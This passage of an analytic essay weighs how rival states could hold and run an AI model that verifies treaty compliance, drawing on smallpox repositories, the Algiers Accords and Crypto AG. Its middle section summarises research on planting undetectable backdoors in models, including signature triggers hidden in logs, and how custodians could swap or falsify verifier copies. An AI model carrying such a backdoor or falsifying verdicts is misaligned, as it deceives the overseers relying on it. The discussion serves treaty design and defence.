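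B might therefore accept A's verifier only until it could build its own. BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS, took 26 years to reach worldwide service, but B could match A's original verifier much sooner if its laboratories were 6 to 12 months behind A's.

### Cross-custody

B could instead propose that each state host one verifier that the other needs. The machine in A would read A's logs and report to B, and the machine in B would read B's logs and report to A, so neither state would have to send its logs abroad. Either state could retaliate if it lost access. If A closed its machine for six weeks of repairs, for example, B could close its own until A's reopened.

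A custodian is less likely to interfere with a service when its own people need it. GPS offers some support for this idea. The United States used to deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate. In 1990, it stopped doing so because American troops preparing for the Gulf War had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones. It resumed the practice after the war.

The threat of retaliation should give a state that is cheating in secret good reason to keep its machine open, because such a state wants the agreement to continue and its rival to keep observing the limits. But that state could falsify the verdicts instead, and its rival can't retaliate against a substitution it hasn't noticed. The threat would do little against a state that has decided to abandon the agreement and no longer cares what the verifier reports about its rival. Carrying out the threat would also leave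 both sides without verification.

The states could swap the machines' roles, so that A's machine judged B and B's machine judged A. Neither state could then clear itself. But each would have to send its secret logs to the other's territory, and either could falsely issue a verdict of "broken" against its rival. The hostage would also be worth less, since A could check B on its own machine and would need only B's logs.

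A and B would also have to choose which models to run. If each host used a model from its own laboratories, each state would depend on a model its rival had built. If both machines ran the same jointly approved verifier, each state would hold a complete copy of the weights.

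## An identical copy for each rival

If neither state will accept the other as sole custodian, each can keep the whole verifier. Each government then relies only on the copy in its own hands. Setting this up might go as follows:

1. A and B put everything that affects the answers into one package: the weights, the program that runs them, the prompt, the settings and the filter on the answers.
2. Technicians from both states watch an operator write the final package to a set of drives.
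3. Each team loads the package onto a computer it brought from home and computes the hash with its own software. A's computer could print any hash A liked, so B does not rely on it.
4. If the two hashes match, both governments sign the hash and publish it.
5. Each team takes a copy home and hashes it again on arrival.
6. When a check is due, each state runs the same evidence through its own copy on hardware it trusts, and they compare answers.

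The last step is harder when the logs are secret, because B can't run its copy of the model on A's logs in its own capital without being able to read them. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. B would therefore send a computer to a guarded room in A, where it and a computer supplied by A would process the same logs. Only the one-word answer would leave the room, after A had seen it, and B's computer would stay until the operators had wiped or destroyed it. Since both states already have the weights, the room has to protect only the logs.

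Suppose A retrains its copy to output "kept" whatever A's logs contain. B's copy still outputs "broken", and B trusts its own copy, so A gains nothing and the disagreement raises questions. If A alters the copy it uses to judge B's logs, it mostly misleads its own government.

A could still use an altered copy to announce a false "broken" verdict against B as a pretext for leaving the agreement, or to answer a true "broken" with a false "kept" so that other countries don't know whom to believe. B can respond by proposing a rerun in front of witnesses, using a file that matches the published hash.

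Neither state can take the verifier away from the other. State A can lock the guarded room or withhold its logs, but it can't use a broken machine as an excuse for long, because State B can send a replacement.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, the file the technicians checked is, for all practical purposes, identical to the one whose hash the governments published. A match does not prove that the checked file is the one running, but this matters less here than under sole custody, because B loads its own copy on its own computer.

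Identical copies also do not prove that the developers planted nothing during training. If A's engineers planted a backdoor to favor A, both copies would contain it, and B's copy would clear A even when running on B's own computer.

And it does not prove that nobody has made another copy, because the hash is the same whether there is one copy or fifty.

### Backdoors planted during training

B might study its copy for years without finding a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, as the verifier sorts logs into "kept" and "broken".

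The trainer of any classifier can build in a backdoor by adding a check for a digital signature. A valid signature in the input then makes the model give whatever answer the trainer wants. Logs are full of random-looking numbers, such as job identifiers, and A could replace some of them with a signature made with its private key. Without that key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ, even by studying the weights. The proof of this assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. B might still notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it.

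In the other result, the backdoor's mechanism is hidden too, but only in a narrow class of models. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. Even with all the weights and the training data, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. A language model has many layers, and training normally adjusts them all. The paper left open whether such a backdoor could survive in a model like that.

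Two later papers extend the attack. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means scrambling the program cryptographically. A and B could leave that step out. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random, fixed and compresses the input, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. With enough compression, no test of the weights can detect the backdoor much better than guessing, however much computing power the tester has. The backdoor is a secret change that its owner can add to any input while barely affecting the output, so the model would give nearly the same output for two quite different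 logs.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key holder's. The model would be unsafe, but the trainer would have no special power over it.

Some defences exist, though none fits a treaty verifier well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker teaches a model purely through the labels on its training examples. It proves that if those examples are enough to teach the model the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the trigger the same way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But B would need examples of logs that set off the backdoor, and A has no reason to produce any before it cheats. The proof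 also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or written directly into the weights.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. After many repeats with fresh random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker can't prepare a wrong answer to it. The method works only if the true answers have a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to split a question like "is there a training run hidden in this log?" into random questions of the same kind.

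A and B are more likely to prevent a backdoor than to find one. The backdoors that are hardest to detect rely on doctored random numbers, so "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) suggests that several parties generate those numbers together. Each state would pick a long random number and publish its hash. After both hashes were published, the states would reveal their numbers and add them. If either number was truly random, neither state could have steered the total.

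The states must then confirm that the training used that total. A cryptographic proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself, so they would probably rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training. They would also have to agree on the data and the code. None of this would help if they adapted a model that one of A's companies had already trained.

### Why identical copies can disagree

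Two unaltered copies of the verifier can give different answers from the same evidence because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the chip rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The verifier may perform up to a trillion additions for each word it reads or writes, and different chips do them in different orders.

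Even a single chip can give different results for the same log. Operators usually process several requests together (batching), and the program may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the batch, which can change the result.

The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model produces, and all the text after it may change too. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off. They got 80 different answers, identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the program to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, although a speed test took about 60 per cent longer. Cankaya's method avoids the slowdown because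 the second machine repeats the original machine's grouping.

Both methods need the same type of chip on each side, which is a problem for rivals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises a state never to trust a chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. If A uses American processors and B uses Chinese ones, their results will sometimes differ in the last digits.

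The states could avoid this by having the verifier compute in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The example verifier already stores each weight in one byte, and a chip can add more than 100,000 products of one-byte numbers exactly in a 32-bit total. Engineers would also need exact whole-number rules for the model's other operations and would have to check that the change hadn't made the verifier less accurate.

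If the copies still don't agree exactly, the states can learn more by comparing the probabilities behind the words than by comparing only the final words. A's machine writes out its reasoning, and B's copy reads the same text and computes how likely it would have been to choose each word. Because both copies follow one text, a small difference early on can't make their reasoning diverge. The states can measure beforehand how far unaltered copies differ on the two kinds of chip and set a tolerance from that. They could treat a verdict as unsettled when the scores for "kept" and "broken" are closer together than the tolerance. A loose tolerance would be dangerous, though, because a cheat could make small changes that alter the verdict only in close cases.

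The treaty also has to specify what happens after a mismatch. If rounding changed one verdict in 10,000, the 30,000 verdicts a year in the earlier example would produce about three false alarms a year. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. If the states treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off violations as errors. The paper recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. For A and B, an early step could be to rerun both copies on a third machine.

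### Building duplicates and choosing at random

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with their instruments. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on ways to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead, and they developed a radiation detector that shows only a red or a green light. Like the verifier's one-word answer, the light protects the warhead's secrets but gives the inspectors little sign of whether the result is correct.

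One solution is to build several identical detectors and let the inspecting side pick at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host builds ten, and the inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine. If the host rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one of them, provided they can recognise a rigged part. If it rigged exactly one, it succeeds only if they choose that one for use, and most states would not risk a treaty on a one-in-ten chance.

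States have also inspected each other's equipment without using duplicates. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft instead.

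A and B could use random selection for the computers in the guarded room. B would bring ten identical machines, and A would choose one to read its logs and take the rest apart. This should catch a hidden transmitter or an extra memory chip in some of the machines. It would not catch a flaw in the design unless A recognised the flaw when taking the machines apart. Modern processors are also too intricate for anyone to prove they are free of tampering, so random selection works best for cables, power supplies and simple circuits.

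A gains nothing by choosing a copy of the weights at random, because the hash shows that all copies are the same. Examining a copy doesn't use it up, so nobody has to keep separate copies for running and for study. But studying the weights reveals little about the model's behavior. Engineers know what each part of a simple detector should do, but nobody can work out from a trillion weights how the model would answer every possible log. Random choice is still useful for things that vary, such as the stretches of training to rerun or the test logs to try.

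### Giving the rival the model

The main objection to identical copies is that the arrangement itself gives each state the whole model. If A built the model, B gains all its abilities and can search in private for logs that fool it. A can't take the copy back if the agreement fails.

Bucknall and colleagues list this kind of gain among the reasons a leading state may refuse to cooperate with a rival on AI safety. They also describe a case in which sharing worked, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, in the early 1960s. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about weapons. A verifier is much harder to separate from the abilities that A wants to protect, because B needs the whole model to run its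 own copy.

The objection seems decisive for a frontier model from A's laboratories, unless A values the agreement more than its lead. It is weak if B can already download an equally good model, or if the states trained the verifier together and their laboratories are equally advanced. If only a frontier model is good enough, the leading state will want an arrangement that lets its rival use the model without having its weights.

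Under the rules in force in late 2026, American law would not automatically forbid the handover. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. That May it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the control. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, rescinded that rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, this removed the export category for model weights. Other licensing rules, such as those for military and intelligence users, could still apply, and a treaty verifier might well go to such a user.

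The government can also restrict a particular model by sending its developer a letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such letter, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. A similar letter might require an American company to get a licence before B's technicians could take part in the joint check of the package, even on American soil.

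These rules would constrain a company more than the government, which could issue the licence for an agreement it had signed. If B were China, it would also need chips to run its copy. The United States requires a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese companies, so running both copies on identical American chips to make their outputs match exactly would probably require a second licence.

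## How many copies to keep

Every extra runnable copy of the verifier makes it less likely that A and B will be left without one, but more likely that somebody will steal one. Sole custody needs only one copy. If each rival keeps its own, there are two, and the states might want a third in case a war closes both sites.

Suppose the states keep n copies loaded on machines and ready to answer. Each copy has probability u of being out of service on the day the states need a check, and probability p of being stolen over a year. Assume for now that what happens to each copy is independent of what happens to the others. The states have no verifier only if all n copies are down, which has probability u<sup>n</sup>, so at least one copy works with probability 1 − u<sup>n</sup>. One theft is enough to do the damage. All n copies stay safe over the year with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so thieves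 get at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The table uses u = 5 per cent and p = 1 per cent. Both figures are invented, since nobody has records of how often a guarded treaty model breaks down or gets stolen.

| Copies that can run | Chance that at least one works | Chance of at least one theft in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 2.97% |

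If the verifier has to run all year, the states will be without it for about 18 days with one copy, about 22 hours with two and about an hour with three. The third copy therefore prevents less than a day of outage, but adds almost as much theft risk as the second.

### When to stop adding copies

Going from n copies to n + 1 cuts the chance of a total outage from u<sup>n</sup> to u<sup>n+1</sup>, a fall of u<sup>n</sup>(1 − u). It raises the chance of a theft by p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The next copy is therefore worth adding while

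u<sup>n</sup>(1 − u) × loss from an outage > p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> × loss from theft.

If the states already have one copy, the two probabilities are 0.0475 and 0.0099, so a second copy is worth keeping only if theft is less than about 4.8 times as bad as an outage. For a third copy, the probabilities are 0.002375 and 0.009801. The states should want a third copy only if an outage, which would leave them without a verifier, is more than about 4.1 times as bad as theft.

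The size of each loss depends on the agreement. If the verifier looks for training runs that last 90 days and the data centres keep their logs, a two-week breakdown does little harm, because the operators can check the logs afterwards. A breakdown is much worse if the two governments are in a crisis and need to know within a day whether an accusation is true. The loss from theft is close to zero if the verifier is built on published weights, and the states can then run as many copies as they can pay for. If the model is near the frontier, the loss from theft could easily be more than five times the loss from an outage, and the rule then allows only one copy.

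A and B may also agree on every probability but disagree about the losses, and the formula can't settle that disagreement. If A's laboratory built the model, A might consider theft ten times as bad as an outage and want a single copy. B has less to lose from theft and relies on the verifier to watch A, so it might consider theft half as bad and want two copies.

### Copies that fail together

Real copies can fail together. They probably run on similar chips and software, so an attacker who finds one flaw could shut them all down. A war between A and B could also close both countries' sites in a day. Suppose each copy is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, and one of those five percentage points comes from causes that stop every copy at once. A second copy then raises availability to 98.8 per cent, instead of the 99.75 per cent expected if failures were independent, and no number of copies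 can raise it above 99 per cent.

But shared flaws also reduce the extra risk of theft that comes with more copies. A thief who can break into every site gains nothing from the second and third copies, because the first already contains the whole model. If thieves always got either every copy or none, the chance of theft would stay at 1 per cent however many copies there were. The states could use different chips and software at each site to make a common breakdown less likely, but a thief would then have several different systems to try and would need a flaw in only one.

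The sites are also unlikely to be equally secure. If the first has a 1 per cent chance of theft and the second 5 per cent, the combined risk is about 6 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the weaker site, which a sensible thief would target first.

For denial of access, it matters more who controls the copies than how many there are. Three machines in A's territory protect B against fires and broken cooling, but A can refuse access to all three at once. B needs at least one copy that A can't reach. (The people who hold the pieces of a split key can fail together too.)

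### Encrypted copies

The calculation includes only copies that can run. Encrypted copies stored without the key are cheap to make and add almost nothing to the risk of theft. They protect against permanent loss if, for example, a fire destroys the only working machine, but nobody can use them until someone brings the key and loads the decrypted weights onto suitable processors.

Encrypted copies can replace most of what a second running copy would provide if a spare machine is kept ready without the weights. Suppose the working machine breaks down once a year and takes 18 days to repair, an outage rate of about 5 per cent. If the operators can load the spare from an encrypted copy within a day, the verifier is available 99.7 per cent of the time, nearly as much as with two running copies. The readable weights are on only one machine at a time, provided that the operators can wipe the broken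 one. This looks like a better choice than a second running copy unless the states can't wait a day for an answer. It doesn't stop whoever controls the key or the spare machine from denying the states access to the verifier.

The key now has the same problem the weights had. Each extra copy makes it harder to lose and easier to steal, and the same two formulas apply. The states also cannot recall encrypted files they have handed out, so if the key leaks in five years, anyone who kept a file can open it.

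### The smallpox repositories

Rival states have already had to decide how many places should keep something dangerous that they still wanted to use. The only official stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

Many more laboratories used to hold the smallpox virus. In 1975, with the disease nearly gone, the World Health Organization (WHO) began asking governments and 823 virus laboratories whether they had it. At least 75 laboratories did, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the campaign's official history. The chapter's argument for reducing the number was that fewer laboratories meant less risk of an escape, which is the same reasoning as the theft formula. If each laboratory had a 1 per cent chance of letting the virus out in a year (again an invented figure), the chance of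 at least one escape that year would be 53 per cent with 75 laboratories and 2 per cent with two.

In 1978, about ten months after the last known natural case of smallpox, an outbreak was linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. By the end of 1979 seven laboratories still had the virus, and by the end of 1981 only four did. Britain, the Netherlands and Japan sent their stocks to the American Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. South Africa kept its stock longer because it was politically isolated and feared that without the virus it would have trouble diagnosing a suspected case. It agreed to destroy the stock once a British scientist supplied cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which were safe to handle and good enough for comparison, and did so in December 1983 while that scientist watched. A state that fears losing access to the AI verifier might likewise give up its own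 running copy in exchange for a weaker model that isn't worth stealing.

That left Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. WHO authorises and inspects the two sites but doesn't hold the virus. Its limited power became clear in 1994, when Russia moved its collection from Moscow to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia, without WHO's prior approval, as the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* recounts. The Moscow building had poor security, so the move may well have been an improvement, but a custodian still made the decision unilaterally.

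Since 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, has required an inspection of each site every two years. WHO sends independent experts, usually during annual maintenance, when the staff have decontaminated the laboratory and visitors can enter areas that are usually hard to reach. It publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. In its 2017 report on Atlanta, WHO said the CDC remained responsible for safe storage. Inspections have at times fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

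The arrangement has also survived bad relations between WHO and one of the custodians. When President Trump ordered the United States to leave the organisation, experts feared this would end WHO's oversight of the American stock, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025). Inspectors still visited Atlanta in April and May 2026, and WHO (2026) reported nothing that needed immediate correction. They had visited VECTOR in November 2025.

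### The vials in the cold room

For three decades the official number of sites holding variola, the virus that causes smallpox, was wrong. On 1 July 2014 a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, and found 12 cardboard boxes containing 327 old glass vials. The labels on six of them named variola or its milder form. FDA (2016) dated the vials to between about 1946 and 1964 but could not establish who had made them or how they had reached the room. The agency had not made a complete inventory when other laboratories were giving up their stocks. An official carried the boxes by hand to another building inside a larger cardboard box.

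That October, WHO's advisory committee reported that tests had shown the virus was still viable and that a search of American government laboratories had found no more. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 under WHO observation.

Nobody appears to have been hiding anything. The history of the campaign had warned in the 1980s that laboratories might have forgotten vials in their freezers. It mentioned finds in California and Tanzania in 1979, and virologists who had declared in good faith that they held no virus and then discovered some. An inspector who visits only declared sites will not find such vials, and A and B would have the same difficulty finding a technician's old backup drive.

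### Why two sites never became none

A WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus in 1986. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) lists the end of 1993, June 1995 and June 1999 as the successive dates for destruction. In a 1998 survey of WHO's 191 member states, 74 of the 79 that replied favoured destruction and only one opposed it. The World Health Assembly then allowed the two countries to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission.

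In 2011 about 20 countries, among them Iran, Malaysia and Thailand, demanded the immediate destruction of the remaining smallpox virus stocks, while the European Union, Canada and China backed keeping them for longer, Dawn reported. Supporters of retention want live virus for developing tests, vaccines and drugs. Opponents say that the research no longer justifies the risk. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee agreed by consensus that the stocks should be kept, and the Assembly endorsed this in 2024. It plans another review in 2029 or sooner.

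Distrust makes it harder to get rid of the last two stocks of smallpox virus. In 2014 The Independent expected tension over Ukraine to increase suspicion that the United States or Russia would secretly keep some of its virus. Neither could have proved that it hadn't, and the vials found in Bethesda showed that a government may not know about all the virus it has. A and B should therefore agree on the number of copies before anyone makes the first one, because a state that already has a copy may never give it up.

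### Vials and files

The comparison with smallpox fails most seriously on copying. Growing more virus takes living cells, a secure laboratory and trained staff, and a vial stolen from a well-kept freezer leaves a gap in the inventory, whereas a thief can copy the verifier perfectly and leave no gap. Inspectors cannot detect copies elsewhere by counting the drives in a vault, so visits every two years would be close to useless against theft. Inspectors would have to watch the machine whenever the weights were readable and control every cable and drive that left the room. Even then, the states could not be sure at the end of a year whether anyone had stolen a copy, which makes it very hard to estimate p from experience.

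The virus in Bethesda was still viable after at least fifty years, and it had become more dangerous because most countries had stopped vaccinating. Stolen verifier weights, by contrast, would lose much of their value as open models caught up, though a cheating state could go on testing forged logs on them for as long as A and B used that version.

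## Escrow with a neutral party

A leading state that won't give its rival the weights might still give them to a third country. This would be a form of escrow, in which parties who don't trust each other deposit something with an outsider, who may release it or allow its use only on agreed conditions. When someone buys a house, for example, a lawyer may hold the buyer's money until the seller signs over the deed. An escrow has depositors, a custodian, a release condition and somebody who certifies that the condition holds. The certifier is easy to overlook. A lawyer can see whether a deed is signed, but if the condition were that the roof is sound, a surveyor would have to decide, and would then have more power over the sale than the lawyer.

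Software companies already use escrow for source code, which is similar to weights. A customer that depends on a program may ask the supplier to deposit the code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

A and B would deposit the verifier's weights, and a neutral state, N1, would be the custodian. Neither depositor would receive them, so the conditions would cover what N1 does with the weights. N1 might have to run the verifier whenever either government sent a signed request, replace it only when both had signed the new hash, and destroy it when the agreement ended. A computer can check the first two conditions by verifying signatures, but the last takes judgement. If A announces that B's cheating has ended the agreement and B denies it, somebody has to tell N1 whether to destroy the weights.

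### Storing the weights or running the model

N1's power depends mostly on whether it runs the model. If it only stores the encrypted file and someone else holds the key, N1 can't read the weights or swap the file unnoticed. If it refused to hand the file over, A and B could use a copy stored elsewhere. Such a neutral party is almost harmless, but it also solves very little, because A and B still have to agree on where to decrypt and run the weights.

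If N1 runs the verifier, its machines hold the readable weights and both states' logs. N1 could copy either, substitute an altered model or shut the verifier down for repairs, as A could under sole custody. B is still better off than under sole custody, since N1 has no forbidden training run to hide. A is worse off in that its logs now go abroad too. Giving N1 only one piece of a split key would limit what it could do with the stored file, but not with the weights in its machines' memory.

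### The Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States used escrow in 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran still held 52 Americans fourteen months later. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Neither government wanted to release what it held before it was sure the other would do the same.

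Algeria carried messages between them and, on 19 January 1981, issued the terms as a declaration of its own, which each side accepted separately. The declaration and the undertakings attached to it set this order:

1. The United States moves Iranian gold, cash and securities worth $7.955 billion into an account at the Bank of England. The account is in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent.
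2. Algeria's central bank reports that the assets have arrived, and Iran lets the 52 Americans leave.
3. The Algerian government certifies that they have left Iran safely.
4. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to pay out. It sends $3.667 billion to New York to repay bank loans to Iran, keeps $1.418 billion in escrow against disputed debts and sends the rest, about $2.87 billion, to Iran.

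The assets arrived and the hostages left on 20 January. Under the declaration by the Government of Algeria (1981), either state could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, but only until Algeria certified the departure. The assets would go back to the United States if Iran withdrew, or if American notice expired while the hostages were still in Iran. If Algeria certified the departure before any notice expired, the payments would go ahead even if the United States objected.

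Iran accepted the Bank of England as the vault even though it belonged to a close American ally. The arrangement had a neutral certifier, a condition that anyone could check by watching an aeroplane land, and rules that left the bank almost nothing to decide. A and B could copy this by having N1 certify requests and writing rules that give whoever runs the machine as little discretion as possible.

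Parts of the arrangement lasted for years. Another escrow account, at a Dutch bank, paid awards to Americans with claims against Iran. An agreement in the *Tractatenblad* (1981), the Dutch treaty series, gave the banks that handled the account immunity from jurisdiction. In 1996 the two governments settled several disputes for $131.8 million, including Iran's case over an airliner that an American warship had shot down in 1988. The settlement used the 1981 arrangement with the Bank of England to pay $70 million of that sum (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). But in 1992 Iran had let the Dutch account fall below its agreed minimum of $500 million, and the escrow agent could not make Iran pay in more. N1 would likewise be unable to make A contribute an upgrade to the verifier.

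Money is also much easier to hold in escrow than a model. The Bank of England couldn't keep a copy of the gold after paying it out. The main release also happened only once, whereas N1 would have to keep running the verifier for years.

### The Iranian money in Qatar

A 2023 arrangement turned out worse for Iran. Washington agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money from South Korean banks as part of a prisoner exchange that Qatar mediated. The money moved to special accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026). Both sides accepted Qatar as a go-between, and South Korea wanted to escape the political pressure of holding the money. According to a note by the law firm Katten, *Humanitarian Channel in Qatar to Administer $6 Billion in Funds*, the terms allowed the money to buy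 only humanitarian goods such as food and medicine, and none of it would go to Iran's government.

The exchange took place on 18 September 2023. Less than three weeks later Hamas, an ally of Iran, attacked Israel, and the Biden administration blocked the money again, after Iran had already released its prisoners. American officials said that Iran would have no access for the foreseeable future and that Washington had kept the right to freeze the account completely, according to a Reuters report, *Iranian source says US has agreed to release frozen Iranian assets* (2026).

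The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the money became part of the peace negotiations. In late June Iran's president announced that Qatar would release the $6 billion, but American officials told the Associated Press that no frozen assets had been released. The next day a spokesman for Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Qatar manages the accounts but does not own the money (*Iran-US Technical Meetings Continue Without High-Level Talks*, 2026). He said the money had not been transferred, and that any transfer depended on agreement between the United States and Iran and on progress in their talks.

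In early November, mediators' sources described a draft deal that included an American concession on unfreezing Iranian funds, according to The Moscow Times' *США и Иран подготовили мирное соглашение со взаимными уступками* (2026). Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the talks had still made no significant progress by 20 November, so the $6 billion was presumably still in Qatar, more than three years after it arrived.

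| | Algiers, 1981 | Qatar, 2023 | A verifier run by N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Iranian gold, cash and securities | $6 billion of Iranian oil money | The weights |
| Custodian | Bank of England, on instructions from Algeria's central bank | Banks in Qatar, under its central bank | N1 |
| Condition | The 52 Americans have left Iran | Humanitarian purchases and, in practice, continued American consent | A signed request from A or B |
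| How often the custodian must act | Once for the main release | At every purchase | At every check |

The United States could not stop the main payments in 1981 once Algeria had certified the hostages' departure, but in 2023 it could still block the money held in Qatar after Iran had released its prisoners. A verifier is more like the 2023 arrangement, since B would need N1's cooperation at every check. The treaty should therefore let either government request a check without the other's consent. Otherwise, A could block any check it expected to fail.

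N1 would also have to keep to that rule under pressure. In August 2026 the American Treasury secretary told countries to cut economic ties with Iran or face retaliation, as Karimi and Rising (2026) reported in *Bessent announces new sanctions to block Iran's revenue streams*. Qatar also had reason to fear Iran, which attacked a tanker full of Qatari oil the weekend before the Iranian president made his announcement, according to the Associated Press' *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026). Even with no stake in the verdict, N1 might close the verifier because a depositor had threatened its trade or ships.

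### Crypto AG

B also has to know that N1 is as neutral as it appears. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and had it sell weakened machines so they could read customers' messages. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The public learned the full story in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters reported on the agencies' internal histories.

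Algeria seems to have been an honest go-between during the hostage crisis, but the United States could read its messages because Algeria and Iran both used Crypto AG's machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the American National Security Agency at the time, told the *Post* that President Carter often asked how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages. The agency could answer about 85 per cent of the time.

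Ordinary checks would probably not have exposed the company. Most of its employees didn't know who owned it. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the arrangement. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993, so customers could not have relied on the Swiss government to warn them either. The Soviet Union and China suspected Western influence and never bought the machines.

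B therefore can't learn much from N1's constitution, its reputation or interviews with its technicians. B would do better to assume that N1 secretly works for A and ask what it could still detect. B would immediately notice if N1 refused to run the verifier. It could catch many altered verdicts by having inspectors hash the loaded file or by rerunning a random sample on another machine. But it might never find out that N1 was passing its logs to A, just as Crypto AG's customers went on sending messages for decades without finding out. If the model came from A's laboratory, A has to worry, likewise, that N1 might secretly give the weights to B.

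### Keeping out an intelligence service

The neutral party, N1, has little reason to falsify a verdict, but it has to defend the weights against intelligence services much larger than its own. The leading AI laboratories are still about two levels short of the RAND security level that the verifier needs. N1 may also want the weights for itself, especially if it has no frontier laboratory.

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The boot of their car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Moscow called the trip routine. Russia was a member of the OPCW, so membership of an organisation doesn't stop a state from attacking it. The Dutch, who expelled the four men, had help from British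 intelligence. N1 might have no such ally, or might look partial if it accepted an ally's help.

A and B could pay for N1's security. Each wants to keep the other and all outsiders away from the weights, so both have good reason to pay for strong defences. But a state that supplies the locks and cameras also knows how to get round them. N1 could take equipment from both and let each inspect what the other had supplied, though they could still miss tampering inside a processor. The site might also have to close if B stopped paying its half.

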